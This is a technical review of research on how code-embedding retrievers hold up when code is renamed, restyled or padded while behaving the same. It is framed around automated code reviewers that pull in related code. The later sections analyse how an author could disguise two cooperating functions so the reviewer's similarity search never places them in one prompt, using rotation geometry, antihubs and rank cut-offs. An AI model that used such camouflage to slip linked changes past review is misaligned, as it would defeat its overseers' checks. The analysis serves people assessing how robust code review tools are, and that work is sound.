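*CLARC* concludes from the Group 2 results that models understand custom types largely through their names. But part of the drop may come from the wording of the benchmark's queries. Under the Group 2 instructions, the language model had to state the types of a function's inputs and outputs, and one example query names the structure `OptAnc` and its two fields, `left` and `right`. Renaming removes these words from the code but not from the query. BM25's results fit this explanation. On the original code, it scored 17.8 in Group 2 and 10.5 in Group 1, on a ranking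 measure that runs to 100. This objection applies less to the drop in Group 1.

Neutral placeholder names usually did less harm than random names. *CLARC* suggests this is because placeholders still distinguish functions from variables and types. Voyage-code-3 was an exception in Group 3, where it did slightly better with random names.

The benchmark also measures how far renaming moved each function's vector. The vector tended to move further when changed names made up more of the function's text, with correlations between 0.19 and 0.76 across four models and all three groups. The number of lines and the complexity of the logic had weaker correlations. Changing more text would be expected to move the vector further, but the result also means that renaming affects some functions much more than others.

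Human-written queries give nearly the same results as the generated ones on the original code. For Voyage-code-3 in Group 2, Recall@1 was 85.6% on 125 queries written by experienced engineers and 85.9% on the full set. *CLARC* reports no such check for the renamed code, so it's unclear whether human wording would make the losses from renaming larger or smaller.

### Training on renamed code

An obvious response is to train the model on code without meaningful names. *CLARC* includes 5,472 training pairs from 99 other projects, and its experiments fine-tuned CodeT5+ and OASIS on the original, neutral and random versions. The measure here is mean reciprocal rank (MRR). For a set of queries *Q*,

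$$\text{MRR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_q},$$

where rank_*q* is the position of the correct function. A function in first place contributes 1, one in second place contributes 0.5, and one in tenth place contributes 0.1. *CLARC* multiplies the result by 100.

Training on neutral names raised the MRR of CodeT5+, the weakest embedding model in the comparison, from 15.7 to 38.7 on neutral Group 2 code. It also raised the model's score on the original code from 46.7 to 60.6, so the gap between the two narrowed only from 31 points to 22.

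In Group 2, training OASIS on random names lowered its MRR on random names from 60.2 to 45.4 and its MRR on the original code from 88.3 to 68.2. So this kind of fine-tuning doesn't remove the dependence on names, and it can damage a model that already works well.

This falls well short of showing that training can't help. The training set was small, and the experiments covered only two fairly small models. OASIS had already been trained on data designed to make it more robust, and before fine-tuning, its performance dropped less after renaming than that of the other two open models. More varied training data might help more than another few thousand renamed functions.

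### Helper functions and file placement

Placement affects retrieval partly because tools split code into units. If a function and its helper are in the same unit, finding either brings both into the prompt. Group 3 of *CLARC* allows a comparison between a version that stores the main function and its helpers as separate units and one that merges them into a single snippet.

At first sight, merging makes an enormous difference. Voyage-code-3's Recall@1 on the original code was 27.3% with separate units and 74.4% with merged ones. But these two figures have different denominators. For one query, recall in the top *k* is

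$$\text{Recall@}k=\frac{\text{relevant units in the top }k}{\text{all relevant units}}.$$

Suppose a main function and its two helpers are stored separately. All three count as relevant, but only one can rank first, so even a perfect retriever gets a Recall@1 of only 1/3. If the three were stored together as one relevant unit, ranking it first would give a Recall@1 of 1.

MRR gives a fairer comparison because it counts only the main function when the units are separate. The comparison is still imperfect because merging also changes the competing units.

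| Embedding model | Original names, separate | Original names, merged | Neutral names, separate | Neutral names, merged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Voyage-code-3 | 80.5 | 85.4 | 31.4 | 58.6 |
| OpenAI large | 74.5 | 78.8 | 21.4 | 29.4 |
| OASIS | 73.7 | 63.5 | 29.1 | 36.1 |
| Nomic Embed Code | 80.6 | 64.9 | 27.2 | 34.2 |
| CodeT5+ | 47.8 | 17.8 | 5.4 | 5.2 |

With the original names, merging helped two models a little and hurt three. *CLARC* reports a more general benefit, but bases this partly on the recall figures. With neutral names, merging helped every model except CodeT5+ and nearly doubled Voyage-code-3's score. *CLARC*'s explanation, which seems plausible, is that the helper's code shows what a call does when the call no longer has a meaningful name.

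Merging may hurt some models because of the order of the code. In *CLARC*'s example, the helper comes first and the main function last. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz et al., 2025) found that retrievers for ordinary text put too much weight on the beginning of a document and favour short documents. A code retriever with the same biases would score a merged snippet largely on its helper. Nobody seems to have tested this on *CLARC*.

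The recall figures for separate units are still useful for judging how often a search finds a main function and its helpers together. With the original names, Voyage-code-3's top 20 contained 64.7% of the relevant units on average. Its MRR of 80.5 means that at most about a fifth of the main functions ranked below 20th, so most of the missing units must have been helpers. The query describes what the main function does, and a helper may do something quite different. With neutral names, the share of relevant units in the top five fell from 51.0% to 20.9%.

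*CLARC* didn't move any code between files, and it merged snippets based on function calls, regardless of folder. If a tool stores each function separately, moving a helper to another file might change only its path. But the path can matter, as it did for the retriever that Fehr and colleagues trained.

File names also matter when a language model decides which files to open. Gupta and colleagues tested this with Agentless, a system that shows a model the repository's folder tree and asks which files are likely to contain a reported fault. With GPT-4o, the chosen files included the faulty one for 79% of 300 GitHub issues. Adding a short generated description of each file raised this to 86%, and raised the figure for GPT-4o mini from 70% to 78%.

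In one issue from Django, a web framework, the fault was in `enums.py`, but the system changed the code for model fields instead. When the tree included descriptions, it found the right file. Gupta and colleagues report that descriptions help most when file names don't make the contents clear. The study shows that file names leave out useful information. The researchers didn't rename or move any files, so they didn't measure how much harm a misleading name or folder would do.

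### Searching with English and searching with code

The queries in both benchmarks are English descriptions, but a reviewer that starts from a changed function often searches with code. The percentages above may therefore not apply to searches for cooperating units.

In the benchmarks, renaming changes the code but not the query, so it can only remove words the two share. Consistent renaming changes both functions, so the settings form and the cleanup job would still share whatever word replaced `retention_days`, even if that word were less descriptive. The fall in Recall@1 could therefore overstate the effect of consistent renaming on a search from one function to the other. Only tests that compare code with code can measure by how much.

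The benchmarks apply more directly to tools that search in plain language. A reviewing agent that searched the way Cursor's coding agent does might use the query "Where does the service delete old files?" The name `nightly_cleanup` would help it find the job. If a placeholder replaced that name, only words such as `delete` and `created` would be left to match. A reviewer that builds its query from the title of a pull request depends on names in a similar way.

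Neither study tested names that are meaningful but misleading. A name like `func_0` would make a human reviewer suspicious in most codebases, but an ordinary name that describes the wrong subject might go unnoticed. Such a name could also lower the function's similarity to relevant queries at least as much as a placeholder does.

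## How far does a code embedding move when the code is rewritten but behaves the same?

With the best recent embedding models, a program's embedding doesn't move very far. After heavy renaming and reformatting, the old and new versions of a program still had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 with Voyage-code-3, compared with about 0.71 with the older UniXcoder. These code-to-code results look much milder than the losses in the tests with English queries. The difference is partly real and partly due to what each experiment changed and measured.

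### 4,500 rewrites of short programs

A semantics-preserving rewrite changes the source text and leaves the program's behaviour the same. For *Lost in the Latent Space*, the researchers took 100 short programs in each of C++, Java and Python and had a language model, GPT-5.4, rewrite them in five ways:

- changing loops, branches and conditions
- changing literals, declarations and containers
- changing local names, whitespace, line breaks and comments
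- changing function boundaries, for example by moving code into a helper function
- adding inert code, such as a branch that never runs or a helper that nothing calls

Each kind of change came in three strengths, for a total of 4,500 rewrites. The researchers kept a rewrite only if it passed 100 tests and a second model, Claude Opus 4.5, confirmed that it made the requested change and no other substantive change. They also inspected a fifth of the rewrites by hand.

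They then embedded every original program *x* and its rewrite *x*′ with 14 models and measured how far the vector *f* had moved:

$$\text{shift}(x,x')=\bigl(1-\cos(f(x),f(x'))\bigr)\times 100.$$

A shift of 0 means the two vectors point the same way, and a shift of 100 means they are at right angles. If a rewrite moved the toy vector for `save_retention` from (3, 4, 0) to (3, 4, 1), the cosine between the two would be 25/(5√26), or about 0.981, so the shift would be about 1.9.

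The table gives the average shift for the strongest edits with seven of the models.

| Embedding model | Loops and branches | Data and declarations | Names, layout and comments | Function boundaries | Inert code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Voyage-code-3 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.7 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Jina-Code-1.5B | 6.9 | 10.1 | 9.3 | 14.4 | 27.2 |
| CodeR | 7.3 | 10.2 | 12.2 | 15.4 | 22.1 |
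| OpenAI large | 7.6 | 11.4 | 13.8 | 17.7 | 17.9 |
| Llama-Embed-8B | 11.3 | 16.9 | 18.5 | 24.4 | 30.7 |
| UniXcoder | 16.7 | 24.3 | 28.8 | 37.1 | 45.3 |

Shifts of 5.1, 18.5 and 28.8 correspond to angles of about 18, 35 and 45 degrees. UniXcoder's embeddings moved further than those of the other 13 models for every kind and strength of edit. Le-Anh and colleagues used UniXcoder as their embedding baseline when they tested dependency retrieval, which is another reason to expect newer models to behave differently from their baseline.

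Changes to loops and branches moved the vectors least for all 14 models. Strong additions of inert code moved them most for 13 of them. For OpenAI's small model, changes to function boundaries moved them more than inert code did. Changes to names, layout and comments usually fell in between.

The order is different for light edits. In eight models, including all three sizes of Qwen3 and both of OpenAI's newer models, changes to names, layout and comments produced the largest shift of the five kinds of edit. The absolute shifts were small, from 1.4 for E5-Base to 6.6 for UniXcoder. But programmers make light edits to names and comments all the time, and in these models such edits shift the embedding more than equally light changes to the logic.

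The researchers counted an edit as "strong" if it changed more than 0.66 of a program's blocks (roughly, its statements). If each line of `save_retention` is one block, renaming the parameter `store` changes two of the three lines, or 0.67. That one rename would count as a strong edit, although most of the function's words would stay the same.

The names category covers only local names, so the function's own name probably stayed the same in most rewrites. The category also combines name changes with changes to whitespace, line breaks and comments, so the shift can't be divided among them. A team that wanted to know how renaming alone affects its retriever would have to measure that separately.

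This experiment may understate how far changing function boundaries moves an embedding in a real retriever. The model embedded the whole program as one text, so code that moved into a helper was still part of the input. A tool that stores each function separately would give the helper its own vector, and the original function's vector would no longer reflect the moved code.

Semantic camouflage changes only names, comments and layout, so adding inert code goes beyond it, and a static analyser can often flag a branch that never runs or a function that nothing calls. But the result also applies to ordinary code, because old debugging branches and unused helpers are common in large repositories and seem to make a function's vector a poorer match for what the function does.

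### How large is a large shift?

The shifts in the table are hard to compare between models because models differ in how widely they spread their vectors. As an invented example, suppose two unrelated functions typically have a cosine of 0.80 in one model and 0.20 in another. On the table's scale, the distance from identical to unrelated is then 20 in the first model and 80 in the second. A shift of 5 in the first model is a quarter of that distance, while a shift of 10 in the second is only an eighth, so the rewrite affects the first model more even though its shift is smaller.

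After strong changes to names, layout and comments, embeddings from Ada-002, a 2022 OpenAI model, shifted by only 4.8, less than those from Voyage-code-3. Embeddings from E5-Base, also from 2022, shifted by 6.1. Yet both models were much worse than Voyage-code-3 at finding programs that solve the same problem. Their shifts may be small simply because their vectors lie close together whatever the code does.

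The researchers conclude that models good at finding code by function are less sensitive to rewriting. On average this holds. For strong changes to names, layout and comments, the five models best at finding code by function had a mean shift of 8.3, compared with 15.7 for the five worst. But E5-Base, one of the five worst, moved less than CodeR, the best, for every kind of strong edit. Without a baseline for each model, the averages are only rough evidence.

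In *CreativeBench*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide a reference distance for one embedding model, CodeXEmbed. They study creativity in code generation and score a program partly by its embedding distance from more conventional solutions, so they needed to know whether cosmetic edits could inflate the score. They measured the distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between code and edited versions that behave the same. For comparison, they measured the distance between solutions that three different language models wrote for the same 120 problems, and the average was 0.0813.

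| Edit | Distance moved | Share of the distance between models' solutions |
|---|---:|---:|
| One variable renamed | 0.0008 | 1% |
| Formatting changed | 0.0045 | 6% |
| Short comment added | 0.0075 | 9% |
| Comments added, from 184 to 801 characters | 0.0333 | 41% |

Renaming one variable barely moved the embedding. The shift was equivalent to 0.08 on the earlier table's scale. Long comments moved it about 40 times as far, which is two-fifths of the typical distance between separately written solutions.

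Wang and colleagues describe the embedding as highly stable under typical superficial edits and moderate changes in length. That is fair for the first three rows. The effect of long comments is harder to dismiss, and the paper omits it when comparing the edits with the distance between models' solutions (the 41% comes from simple division). The paper reports this effect as 1.67% of the full cosine range, from −1 to 1, but code embeddings use so little of that range that almost any edit would look tiny by comparison.

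The check also looks very small. The character counts suggest that the long-comment test used a single short program, and Wang and colleagues don't say how many programs they used for any of the edits. In both this check and the larger experiment, though, adding text that the program never runs moved the vectors more than changing a few names did.

### Same job or same author

The shifts compare a program with its edited version, but a retriever has to choose between different programs. The same 14 models differ in what makes two programs' embeddings similar.

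*Lost in the Latent Space* tests this with two searches. In the first, the query is a solution to a programming-contest problem, and the model has to find solutions to the same problem in two other languages. The collection holds 3,712 problems, each with one solution in C++, one in Java and one in Python. In the second, the query is a contest entry by one of 50 programmers, and the model has to find that programmer's other entries in the same language. Both searches use Hit@10, the share of queries with at least one correct result in the top ten.

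| Embedding model | Same problem found (%) | Same author found (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| CodeR | 99.6 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1 | 32.3 |
| Voyage-code-3 | 98.5 | 47.1 |
| Doubao-Large | 86.5 | 60.1 |
| Ada-002 | 50.4 | 93.3 |
| OpenAI large | 50.0 | 94.8 |
| E5-Base | 14.7 | 93.5 |
| Llama-Embed-8B | 14.2 | 97.3 |
| UniXcoder | 12.6 | 88.8 |

Across all 14 models, the same-problem and same-author scores had a correlation of −0.932, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off. If the 50 authors had equal numbers of entries, picking ten entries at random would find the right author about 18% of the time, so Qwen3-8B's 32.3% is not far above chance. Smaller Qwen3 models favored the same problem over the same author slightly less. From the 0.6-billion-parameter version to the 8-billion one, the same-problem score rose from 94.2% to 99.1%, and the same-author score fell from 41.3% to 32.3%.

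The trade-off may be weaker inside an ordinary repository. The search for code that solves the same problem always compared different programming languages, while the search for code by the same author stayed within one language. Some models may have failed the same-problem search because they match Python with C++ poorly, and they might do much better on two Python functions. Contest programmers also often start every entry from a personal template, which makes their code unusually easy to recognise.

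The vectors still contain information about style, despite the weaker author scores. In a separate test, the researchers trained a small classifier to name the author from the vector alone. With Voyage-code-3, it reached an F1 score of about 0.81 (1 would be perfect), even though the nearest-neighbour search found the right author for less than half of the queries. The style information has little influence on which vectors are nearest, and a simple retriever uses only nearness.

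If one author wrote both the settings form and the cleanup job, their shared style probably brings their embeddings closer together in a model like Llama-Embed-8B or OpenAI's large model. Similar naming, spacing and comments would make the retriever slightly more likely to return one with the other. The author could weaken this effect by writing the two in different styles, either deliberately or just because they were written two years apart.

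The benefit could also be small. If one person wrote most of the repository, or the team runs an automatic formatter, hundreds of unrelated functions share the same style and their embeddings move closer too.

With a model like Voyage-code-3 or Qwen3-8B, style should matter much less, so an author would gain little by disguising it. A shared style also wouldn't help the reviewer connect related code that does different jobs, such as saving a form field and deleting old files, because these models are good at separating such code. Both points are inferences, since the researchers only searched for code with the same purpose or the same author.

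### Searching with rewritten code

Another set of experiments measured what rewriting does to an actual search. The comparison of 17 embedding models that supplied the indexing speeds in the first section also includes a test in which both the query and the stored code are programs. Its researchers used CodeNet, a collection with many solutions to each problem, and had a small language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, rewrite the code in four ways:

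- a cleaner style with explanatory comments
- the cleaner style with all comments and docstrings removed
- the cleaner style with names replaced by `v1`, `v2` and so on, in order of appearance
- the cleaner style with comments removed and names replaced

The experiments covered every combination of original and rewritten queries with original and rewritten stored code, in Java and Python, for three models. The measure was precision in the top 50, the share of the first 50 results that solve the same problem as the query.

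The cleaner, commented style greatly helped Code Llama, a weaker model built to generate code rather than search it. When both sides had this style, its precision rose from 20% to 48% on Java and from 44% to 73% on Python. The precision of CodeXEmbed, one of the strongest models in the comparison, rose from 87% to 92% on Java, while that of Nomic Embed Code fell by 2 points on Python. The researchers report that the best models remain "invariant under style, comment, and identifier perturbations", while weaker ones swing by up to 30 points.

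One of their own results contradicts this. On Java, CodeXEmbed's precision fell from 87% to 72% on the version without comments, or from about 43 correct programs in a list of 50 results to about 36.

The starting figure of 87% matches the score when both the query and the stored code are original, whereas rewritten code with comments scored 92%. If original code is the baseline, the 15-point fall to 72% combines the effects of the new style and the missing comments. If the 72% was measured with comments removed from both the query and the stored code, removing them from rewritten code lowered the score by 20 points. If only one side lost its comments, some of the fall would come from the mismatch between the two.

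On any of these readings, a strong model depended heavily on comments in Java. The weak model's swings of 28 and 29 points were improvements from rewriting the programs in a common style, so they don't show how much a disguise would hurt a weak model. On Java, Code Llama scored higher without comments and names than on the original code, because the rewriting had made all the programs more uniform in other ways.

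The researchers don't describe any tests of whether the rewritten programs still worked, whereas the paper with the 4,500 rewrites does. A few broken programs probably wouldn't much change a drop this large, but they make the exact figures less certain.

### One side or both

In *Do not copy and paste! Rewriting strategies for code retrieval*, Gurioli, Pennino and Gabbrielli (2026) tested more directly whether it matters which side changes. To try to improve retrieval, they rewrote code as restyled code, pseudocode (an informal outline of the steps) or a plain English description. They rewrote either the stored code alone or the queries as well, and tested 90 combinations using five embedding models and six benchmarks.

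Rewriting only the stored code made retrieval worse in 56 of the 90 cases. Rewriting both the query and the stored code did better than rewriting only one in 78 cases. The largest gain was for MoSE-18, a small code model, on a benchmark that matches contest solutions across programming languages. When both were rewritten in plain English, its score rose from 0.23 to 0.74 on a ranking measure with a maximum of 1.

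These one-sided changes are often far larger than renaming. Some make the search compare Python with an English paragraph. Restyling code is the change closest to ordinary editing, and its effect was small. On two benchmarks that mix English with code, restyling only the stored side lowered the average score from 0.24 to 0.23, while restyling both sides raised it to 0.25. Replacing only the stored side with English lowered it to 0.21.

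Rewriting both the query and the code helped most when the model was weak and the query was code. Translating both into English raised MoSE-18's average score from 0.12 to 0.33 on the four benchmarks that don't mix code and English, but lowered a small Qwen3 model's average from 0.56 to 0.52. When the queries were already in English, translating the code didn't consistently help.

This suggests that a reviewer with a weak embedding model might work better if a language model rewrote every code unit, including the seed, into one common form before embedding. This would require one language model call for each stored unit and another for each search. It seems unlikely to help much with a strong embedding model, and neither group of researchers tested it on deliberately disguised code.

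Gurioli and colleagues also tested whether a simple geometric measure could predict the harm to retrieval. They calculated how much each one-sided rewrite changed the average cosine between the stored vectors, and found no significant relation between that change and the change in retrieval scores. Their measure differs from how far a single vector moves, but the result is a reason not to predict search results from geometry alone.

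### Why renaming looked worse with English queries

In *CLARC*, with English queries, renaming lowered the Recall@1 of OpenAI's large model by 53 points on functions with custom types. The experiments differ in at least four ways, which explain most of the apparent gap between that drop and a shift of 5 or 14 on a scale of 100.

An English query has little in common with code except its words. "Delete files that have passed the customer's limit" can match `delete`, `files` and `limit`, and losing any of those names removes a match. A query that is itself a program also has loops, operators, library calls and an overall structure. Another program that does the same job will often share several of these, and renaming doesn't change them.

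The studies also differ in the models they tested. Gupta and colleagues' main results come from GIST-large, which is not among the 14. Those 14 vary widely: strong changes to names, layout and comments shifted Doubao-Large by 4.2 and UniXcoder by 28.8. The results agree for the two models that appear both in *CLARC* and among the 14, though two are too few to establish a rule. Voyage-code-3 shifted by 5.1, compared with 13.8 for OpenAI's large model. After renaming, it lost 8 points of accuracy on functions that need only the standard library, while OpenAI's model lost 23.

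The tests of code against code also used weaker edits. *CLARC* replaced the names of functions, variables and custom types all at once. The 4,500 rewrites changed local names, often leaving the function's name and many others in place, and the near-zero result in *CreativeBench* is for renaming one variable. When the recall benchmark removed all the comments, CodeXEmbed's loss on Java was no longer mild.

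Finally, the English tests changed only the code, not the query. The recall benchmark's results for a common style come from changing both in the same way, which is the easiest case for a retriever. Gurioli and colleagues' results support this explanation, since the same rewriting often helped when applied to both and usually hurt when applied to only one.

The numbers still measure different things. With Recall@1, a small movement can turn a success into a failure when another candidate scores almost as high, and a shift of 5 alone doesn't show how many places a function dropped in the ranking.

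Consistent renaming falls between changing one side and changing both. The two functions still share a key, but the author can give every other name a different style and subject. None of these experiments has that pattern. The `v1`, `v2` scheme is the closest, but it gives every program in the collection the same few names, so shared names no longer help identify a particular pair.

### The same job is an easier case than a shared key

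All of these code-to-code searches are easier than the reviewer's problem because the right answer does the same job as the query. A good model can still compare the computations when the names and comments are removed. `save_retention` and `nightly_cleanup` perform quite different computations, so without their names and comments, a similarity search has very little left to match.

A model that relies less on names could therefore do well in every experiment here, since renaming would hardly move its vectors. But it could still be worse at connecting these two functions, because the shared key `retention_days` would do little to bring their vectors together.

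One result from the comparison of 17 models is weak evidence of this drawback. On a Java benchmark of copied code with some statements added, removed or changed, the models that did best elsewhere had a precision of 29% to 42%, while small, older models had 46% to 70%. The researchers suggest that strong models discard the exact wording that identifies such copies. If that is right, they could discard a shared key too. But copies with a few altered lines are very different from cooperating units, and the strong models may have scored lower for some other reason.

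A small shift under renaming limits how far an author can move a function in embedding space, but the function may still have been far from its partner before the renaming. For the toy pair, a robust model might produce a cosine of 0.48 before the renaming and 0.46 after it. The disguise would have had little effect, but a reviewer that drops everything below 0.65 would miss the cleanup job both times.

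## Can an author keep two cooperating units out of the same prompt?

An author can probably keep two cooperating units out of the same prompt if the reviewer relies on one similarity search and has room for only a few results. In a large repository, many cooperating pairs would never share a prompt anyway, and a small drop in similarity can push others out of the results. But an author who can't see the retriever's scores would often be guessing, and nobody appears to have measured how often such guesses would succeed on source code.

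### Every route to a shared prompt

Call the two units *a* and *b*, and let rank_*s*(*x*) be the place of unit *x* on the list that the retriever builds from seed *s*. If each prompt holds one seed and its *k* best matches, the pair stays apart only when all of these hold:

$$\text{rank}_a(b)>k,\qquad \text{rank}_b(a)>k,\qquad \max\bigl(\text{rank}_u(a),\,\text{rank}_u(b)\bigr)>k\ \text{ for every other seed } u.$$

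*a* and *b* stay out of the same prompt only if the reviewer doesn't retrieve *b* when reviewing *a*, doesn't retrieve *a* when reviewing *b*, and never retrieves both when reviewing a third unit. For the settings form and the cleanup job, the third unit might be a test that saves a retention setting, runs the cleanup and checks which files are left.

A third unit can lie close to both units even when they are far from each other. The toy vectors for the two functions were (3, 4, 0) and (0, 3, 4), with a cosine of 0.48. A test whose vector is their sum, (3, 7, 4), has a cosine of 0.86 with each. In general, a unit halfway between two others whose cosine is *x* has a cosine of √((1 + *x*)/2) with both. Even if the author made the vectors for *a* and *b* perpendicular, a unit between them could still have a cosine of 0.71 with each.

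The conditions only matter for units that somebody changes. If nobody edits the cleanup job again, no review starts from it, and the author doesn't have to meet the condition on rank_*b*(*a*). But a pull request often changes several units. If a tool pools the results for all of them into one prompt, there are more ways for both *a* and *b* to end up in it, because one seed can retrieve *a* and another can retrieve *b*.

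A minimum score makes the author's task simpler because cosine similarity is the same in both directions. With a cut-off of 0.65, a pair that scores 0.60 fails whichever unit is the seed.

### Why one unit can find the other but not the reverse

Without a cut-off, the two directions can give very different results. For example, suppose the units are points on a circle, with *a* at 0 degrees, *b* at 40 degrees and ten other units between 45 and 54 degrees. *b* ranks first from *a*, but *a* ranks 11th from *b* because the other ten are all closer, even though the cosine between *a* and *b* is 0.77 in both directions.

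The imbalance can be severe when vectors have hundreds of dimensions. A few points, called hubs, turn up in a disproportionate number of near-neighbour lists, as *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024) describes. Other points never appear on any list, and *scikit-hubness* (2019), which presents a software package for studying the problem, calls them antihubs. If *O*ₖ(*x*) is the number of top-*k* lists that include *x*, the share of antihubs among *n* points is

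$$A^k=\frac{\#\{x:O_k(x)=0\}}{n}.$$

The average of *O*ₖ is always *k* because each of the *n* seeds has *k* places, so every extra place a hub fills leaves one fewer for other units.

If *b* is an antihub, no other seed retrieves it, so the pair can share a prompt only when *b* itself changes. If both units are antihubs, all the conditions hold. In *GICDM* (2026), hubness in random Gaussian data grew with the number of dimensions. Code embeddings are not random data, so a team would have to count the antihubs in its own index.

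In a simple model, the antihubs would be the unusual functions. Suppose each unit's vector has a cosine *p* with a direction common to the whole repository, and the units are otherwise unrelated. In many dimensions, the cosine between two units is then roughly the product of their *p* values. Let routine functions, such as those that save one form field, have *p* = 0.9, and unusual ones *p* = 0.6. Two routine functions then score about 0.81, a routine and an unusual one about 0.54, and two unusual ones about 0.36. Both kinds therefore have routine functions as their nearest neighbours, so a search from either kind misses the unusual ones.

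*High-Dimensional Clustering via Nearest-Neighbor Asymmetry* (2023) describes a similar effect in data with a compact group and a dispersed one. The nearest neighbour of a point in the dispersed group may be in the compact group.

Suppose two unusual functions work together and share a few words, which raises their cosine from 0.36 to 0.50. They still rank below every routine function in the repository. The numbers are invented, but they show how a pair could meet the conditions without any disguise.

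### How far a rewrite could separate a pair

Take a pair with a cosine of 0.60, which puts the vectors 53.1 degrees apart. In the rewriting tests of *Lost in the Latent Space*, strong changes to names, layout and comments shifted Voyage-code-3's vectors by about 0.05 on average, so the cosine between the old and new vectors was 0.95. That is a turn of 18.2 degrees. If θ is the original angle and δ the turn, the new cosine is

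$$\cos\theta\cos\delta-t\,\sin\theta\sin\delta,$$

where *t* describes the direction of the turn. It is 1 if the vector turns directly away from its partner, −1 if it turns directly towards it, and 0 if it turns sideways.

The worst case for the reviewer is *t* = 1, where the angle grows to 71.3 degrees and the cosine falls to 0.57 − 0.25 = 0.32. If the direction is random, *t* averages 0 and the cosine is about 0.57. With vectors of 1,024 numbers, a random *t* is typically about 0.03 from zero, so almost all random turns would leave the cosine between 0.55 and 0.59.

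The effect of a shift therefore depends heavily on its direction as well as its size. Someone who removes the words that two functions share is probably turning one vector away from the other, rather than in a random direction. But names and comments can't turn a vector in just any direction, so 0.32 is a lower limit for a shift of this size, and most rewrites should end up well above it. The 0.05 figure is an average over many programs, and some functions will move further.

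An author who controls both functions can rotate both vectors. Rotating each vector 18.2 degrees directly away from the other would lower their cosine from 0.60 to about 0.01, while rotating each by the same angle in an independent random direction would lower it to 0.54. However, consistent renaming puts some of the same new words in both functions, which could rotate both vectors the same way. If both rotated 18.2 degrees toward a shared direction perpendicular to both original vectors, the cosine would rise to 0.64.

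The embedding model changes these figures a lot. UniXcoder's average shift of 0.29 for the same kind of edit is a turn of about 45 degrees. A random turn of that size would lower the cosine from 0.60 to 0.43, and the worst one would lower it to −0.14. (This compares only how far the vectors turn, since models spread their vectors differently.)

### What the change does to the rank

Whether a fall from 0.60 to 0.57 matters depends on how many other units score between those two values. If *P* is the share of the other *n* units that score above the partner, the expected rank is 1 + *nP*.

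As an illustration, the table gives the partner's expected rank if the other units' cosine similarities with the seed are normally distributed with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Other units in the repository | Before the rewrite (0.60) | Random turn (0.57) | Worst turn (0.32) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 2 | 4 | 422 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 36 | 4,208 |
| 100,000 | 136 | 348 | 42,075 |

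When the prompt has five places, a random turn doesn't hide the partner in the small repository, but a well-aimed one does. In the two larger repositories, the reviewer misses the partner even before any rewriting. With 20 places, even a random turn is enough to push the partner out of the prompt in the middle repository, moving it from 14th to 36th.

So a disguise changes the outcome only for pairs that the retriever would otherwise have found, and a small, poorly aimed change is enough only for pairs near the cutoff. The bell curve is a simplification, because real code has clusters of near-identical functions. A partner whose score falls just below such a cluster drops many places in the ranking at once.

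The text of the competing units matters as well as their number. When Gupta and colleagues removed the names from the correct answer, its mean rank was far worse if the competing units kept their names than if they lost them too.

Adding code to the repository mostly helps the author. A new unit can move the partner down a seed's list but cannot move it up. However, the new unit can become a third seed that retrieves both cooperating units. Deleting old code has the opposite effects.

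### How many pairs can meet at all?

A prompt with one seed and *k* results contains *k*(*k* + 1)/2 pairs. If each of *n* units has a turn as the seed, the prompts together contain at most *n* times as many, out of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs in the repository. The share of pairs that can ever meet is therefore at most

$$\frac{k(k+1)}{n-1}.$$

For 10,000 units, this limit is 0.3% of pairs with *k* = 5, 4.2% with *k* = 20 and about 26% with *k* = 50. It applies to any retriever that returns a fixed number of results for one seed, however good its embeddings are. Cooperating pairs are more alike than random pairs, so the share of them that appear in the same prompt may be far higher than 0.3%. But most pairs of units in a large repository don't share a prompt, which helps an author who wants to keep two units apart.

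A tool that writes its own queries isn't restricted to one list per unit, but it's a separate question whether some query can always return a given pair together. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) studied a general version of this question in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. They asked how many dimensions embeddings need so that, for every set of *k* documents, some query returns exactly that set.

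Their proof treats each query as a point on a sphere of radius 1 and requires every document in the chosen set to score at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. For two different sets, some document *i* belongs only to one and some document *j* only to the other, so the two queries must rank *i* and *j* in opposite orders, each by a gap of at least 2γ. The two queries must therefore be at least 2γ apart.

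Balls of radius γ around the queries then don't overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in *d* dimensions grows with the *d*th power of the radius, so there is room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^*d* queries. Every possible set needs its own query, which gives

$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac1\gamma\right)^d,\qquad d\ge\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}.$$

If the dimension is smaller than this, some sets are out of reach for every query.

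For a reviewer with a small *k*, the bound is very easy to meet. With γ = 0.1, the value that Weller and colleagues use, and 100,000 code units, being able to return any possible set of five requires at least 23 dimensions, and code models commonly have 768 or more. For sets of 1,000, the bound is 2,334 dimensions, more than many models have. But the review only requires the pair to be somewhere on the list, which is a much weaker requirement than returning an exact set of 1,000 units.

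The bound gives only a minimum, so Weller and colleagues also tested the practical limit in the best case. They left out the language model and adjusted the vectors directly, trying to make every pair of documents the top two results for some query. They added documents until this failed, then fitted a curve to the results for small cases. Extrapolating the curve suggests that 768 dimensions would be enough for all pairs among about 1.7 million documents, and 1,024 dimensions for about 4 million. These figures are far beyond the sizes they tested, but they give no reason to think that an ordinary repository is too large for every pair to be retrieved together.

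Actual embedding models did much worse than this best case. Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a collection of 50,000 short invented profiles, each listing things a person likes. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing, and exactly two profiles are correct. The tested models struggled to get even 20% of the correct profiles into the top 100. In a version with only 46 profiles, the best model got fewer than 60% of the correct profiles into its top two.

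Weller and colleagues attribute this to limited dimension, and larger vectors did score better. But their experiment with free vectors needed only 12 dimensions for the 46 profiles, and the models had between 1,024 and 4,096. So a shortage of dimensions can't by itself explain the failure on the small version. The failure must also depend on what the models learn to put in their vectors. Training one model on similar examples barely helped, raising the share of correct profiles in its top ten from almost zero to at most 2.8%.

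In LIMIT, the two correct profiles share one item among many unrelated ones, much as the settings form and the cleanup job share the key `retention_days`. The reviewer's task may be harder, because a LIMIT query names the shared item directly, while a seed unit contains the key along with everything else in the function.

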